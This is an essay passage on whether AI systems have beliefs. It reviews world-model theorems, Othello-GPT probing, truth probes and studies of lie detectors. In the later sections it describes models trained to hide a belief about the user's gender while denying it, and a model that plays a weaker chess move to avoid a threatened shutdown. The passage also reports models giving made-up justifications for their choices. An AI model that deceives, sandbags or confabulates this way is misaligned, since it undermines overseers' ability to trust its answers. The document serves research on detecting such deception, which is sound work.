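*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more encouraging result about behaviour. If a system can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains a predictive model of its environment, and an observer can extract that model from the system's choices.

Suppose a robot has a 0.7 probability of opening a stiff door each time it pushes, and it can close the door and try again. We let it choose between pressing a red button and then opening the door at most k times in 20 pushes, or pressing a blue button and then opening it more than k times. When k is 13, blue is the best choice, because the chance of more than 13 openings is 0.61. When k is 14, red is the best choice, because the chance of at most 14 openings is 0.58. By watching where the robot switches from blue to red, we can learn that the door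 opens about 14 times in 20 without asking the robot about the door or looking inside it.

The theorem says how accurate the extracted model must be. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, and P̂ the estimate. Suppose that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

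|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. If n is only 2, the error could be as large as 0.68, so the estimate is nearly worthless. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all a system's goals concern the very next state, its choices need not carry any information about the size of these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. This is because it only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely that is.

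The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the system can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the system always knows which state it is in. The system must also make the same choice whenever its history and goal are the same. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. The proof for systems that choose at random requires δ to be below one half.

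Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumption about competence. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

This result seems to conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's only because the two observers start with different information. The robot's observer knows its goal because he set the task. Success semantics likewise had to start from what a creature wants. We can infer a great deal from a system's behaviour about how it represents its environment if we know its goals, but otherwise the behaviour is compatible with almost any representation. Evolution didn't give our ancestors explicit tasks, but an animal that has to find food, avoid predators and raise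 young, often planning several steps ahead, is more like the robot than like a creature with one reflex.

A defender of Plantinga can accept all this. The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the environment, and Richens and colleagues say they are not making any deeper claim about what the agent knows. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, but few people would say that the table has beliefs. The theorem also doesn't determine what the states are. A tribe that called each state a different witch could still have a perfect model of how likely each witch is to follow another.

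### The board inside the network

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a model that predicts what will happen next. Others use it to mean a representation of how things are now. The best-known example of such a representation comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid and flip each other's discs.

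In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in sequences of Othello moves. The model never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, but it learned to give legal moves. To test whether it had learned only which moves tend to follow which, the researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact off a network's internal activity. The probes could recover the state of the board.

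A probe might find information that the network doesn't use. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal activity to match a board with one disc changed, and let it continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to playing Othello while an unseen creature calls out legal moves. You look and find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches your game. If you moved a seed and the next call fitted the new arrangement, you would have good reason to think that the creature was using the seeds to choose its calls.

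The first experimenters concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated, nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a much simpler one. The earlier probes had looked for black, white and empty squares, but the network was recording which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. Once the researchers looked for that, they could easily read the board from the network and change its predictions by addition and subtraction. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, without labelled examples.

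These experiments count against the idea that training on outputs leaves a system's internal states unrelated to the world. The network represented the board without being rewarded for doing so, because the board determines which moves are legal. The experiments also show how behavioural and internal evidence can work together. The network's legal moves didn't settle how it produced them, and probing its internal states didn't by itself show that it used the information found there.

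Othello is an easy case, however. The sequences contained only legal moves, so what the network had to predict always fit the facts about the board. Human writing is full of mistakes, lies and fiction, so representing what various people think, as well as what is true, can help a network predict it.

### Looking for truth and finding something else

Levinstein and Herrmann tested ways of finding out what a language model believes. They gave the model LLaMA true and false statements on several subjects and trained probes to tell from the network's internal activity which were true. One probe was right 83 percent of the time on scientific facts, a subject it had not seen before. On denials of some of the same facts, such as the statement that the earth doesn't orbit the sun, its accuracy fell to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Further training that included other denials raised this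 only to 53 percent.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no labels. It looks for any feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its denial, as truth does. The probes mostly detected whether a sentence contained a negation, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training would not remove the underlying difficulty, because a probe might detect that a statement is true and commonly believed, or that it is asserted in textbooks, and these features coincide with truth on most statements we can check.

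### Models trained to lie

If we could tell when a model is lying, we would know something about what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a test of lie detectors by researchers at the AI Security Institute, counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green would earn the same training score whether it was lying, had come to believe the claim, or had learned to produce the words as a reflex.

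The researchers first examined 31 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions, then told it either to be honest or to lie. All four lie detectors they tried worked better on more capable models.

They then trained 13 further models to hide something. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the forms depend on the speaker's gender, it uses the feminine. The researchers checked the reasoning that such models write before answering, and discarded training examples in which the hidden belief did not appear. Three of the detectors performed much worse. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of lies caught and the proportion of honest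 answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector examines | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity when the model answers whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| The model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector was another language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer, and it scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score overstates the detector's ability, since they had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers testing a lie detector need models that are certainly lying, and to be certain of that, they must already have some way of detecting what the models believe.

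They think earlier researchers often lacked one. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. In several cases, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed in 23 percent of new situations that the user was a man. The new models used the gender they had learned in 60 percent of such situations when trained from one base model and 78 percent when trained from the other. Even a model with a firm belief could not have scored 100 percent, because many questions could be answered properly without using it.

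The French translation is better evidence than any number of denials. It shows the supposed belief guiding a kind of action that the training did not specifically target, which is roughly what Law asks for when he says that behaviour helps to fix content. The detectors' poor results show that engineers can train a system to produce a certain output without knowing which beliefs, if any, lie behind it, but they don't show that behaviour is uninformative.

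### What the detectors learned

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which the AI company Anthropic published in August, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid artificially training models to deceive. They instead put models under pressure in 12 kinds of situation and collected about 200,000 examples. In one example, the instructions said that the model would be shut down if its chess rating went above 1,200, and it chose a worse move than the one it had found when told to play well. The researchers asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, asked it again under pressure, and counted a contradiction as a possible lie. When another model reviewed the labels with all the relevant information, about a quarter of them changed.

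Hopkins and colleagues then trained models to report whether they had lied. They measured success by the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. For kinds of lie included in the training, this probability rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any special training. A detector trained to spot false denials of one ability could spot false denials of another, but it was little help with lies about facts. The researchers conclude that the detectors had learned surface features of particular kinds of lie.

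A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training. But it may have recognised lies in the transcripts because it knew the facts, as any well-informed reader could. The models did better when asked whether some other AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves, which suggests that they were judging the text rather than consulting their own beliefs.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure. One is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In some tests, a star marked the correct option in a series of examples and then appeared beside a wrong one. The model chose the starred option and gave a plausible justification that never mentioned the star. It may have made up a reason for a choice it could not explain, as people sometimes do. Another possibility is that some lies were reflexes. Smith and colleagues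 compare such cases to a stick insect, which deceives birds without planning to.

The remaining possibility is that the pressure changed what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they gave it an implausible role and then told it to stop, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. They suspect that it had accepted the first claim and was only acting in the second case. If a model's beliefs can change that easily, its answer to a neutral question shows what it believed when it answered, but may show little about what it believed a moment later under different instructions.
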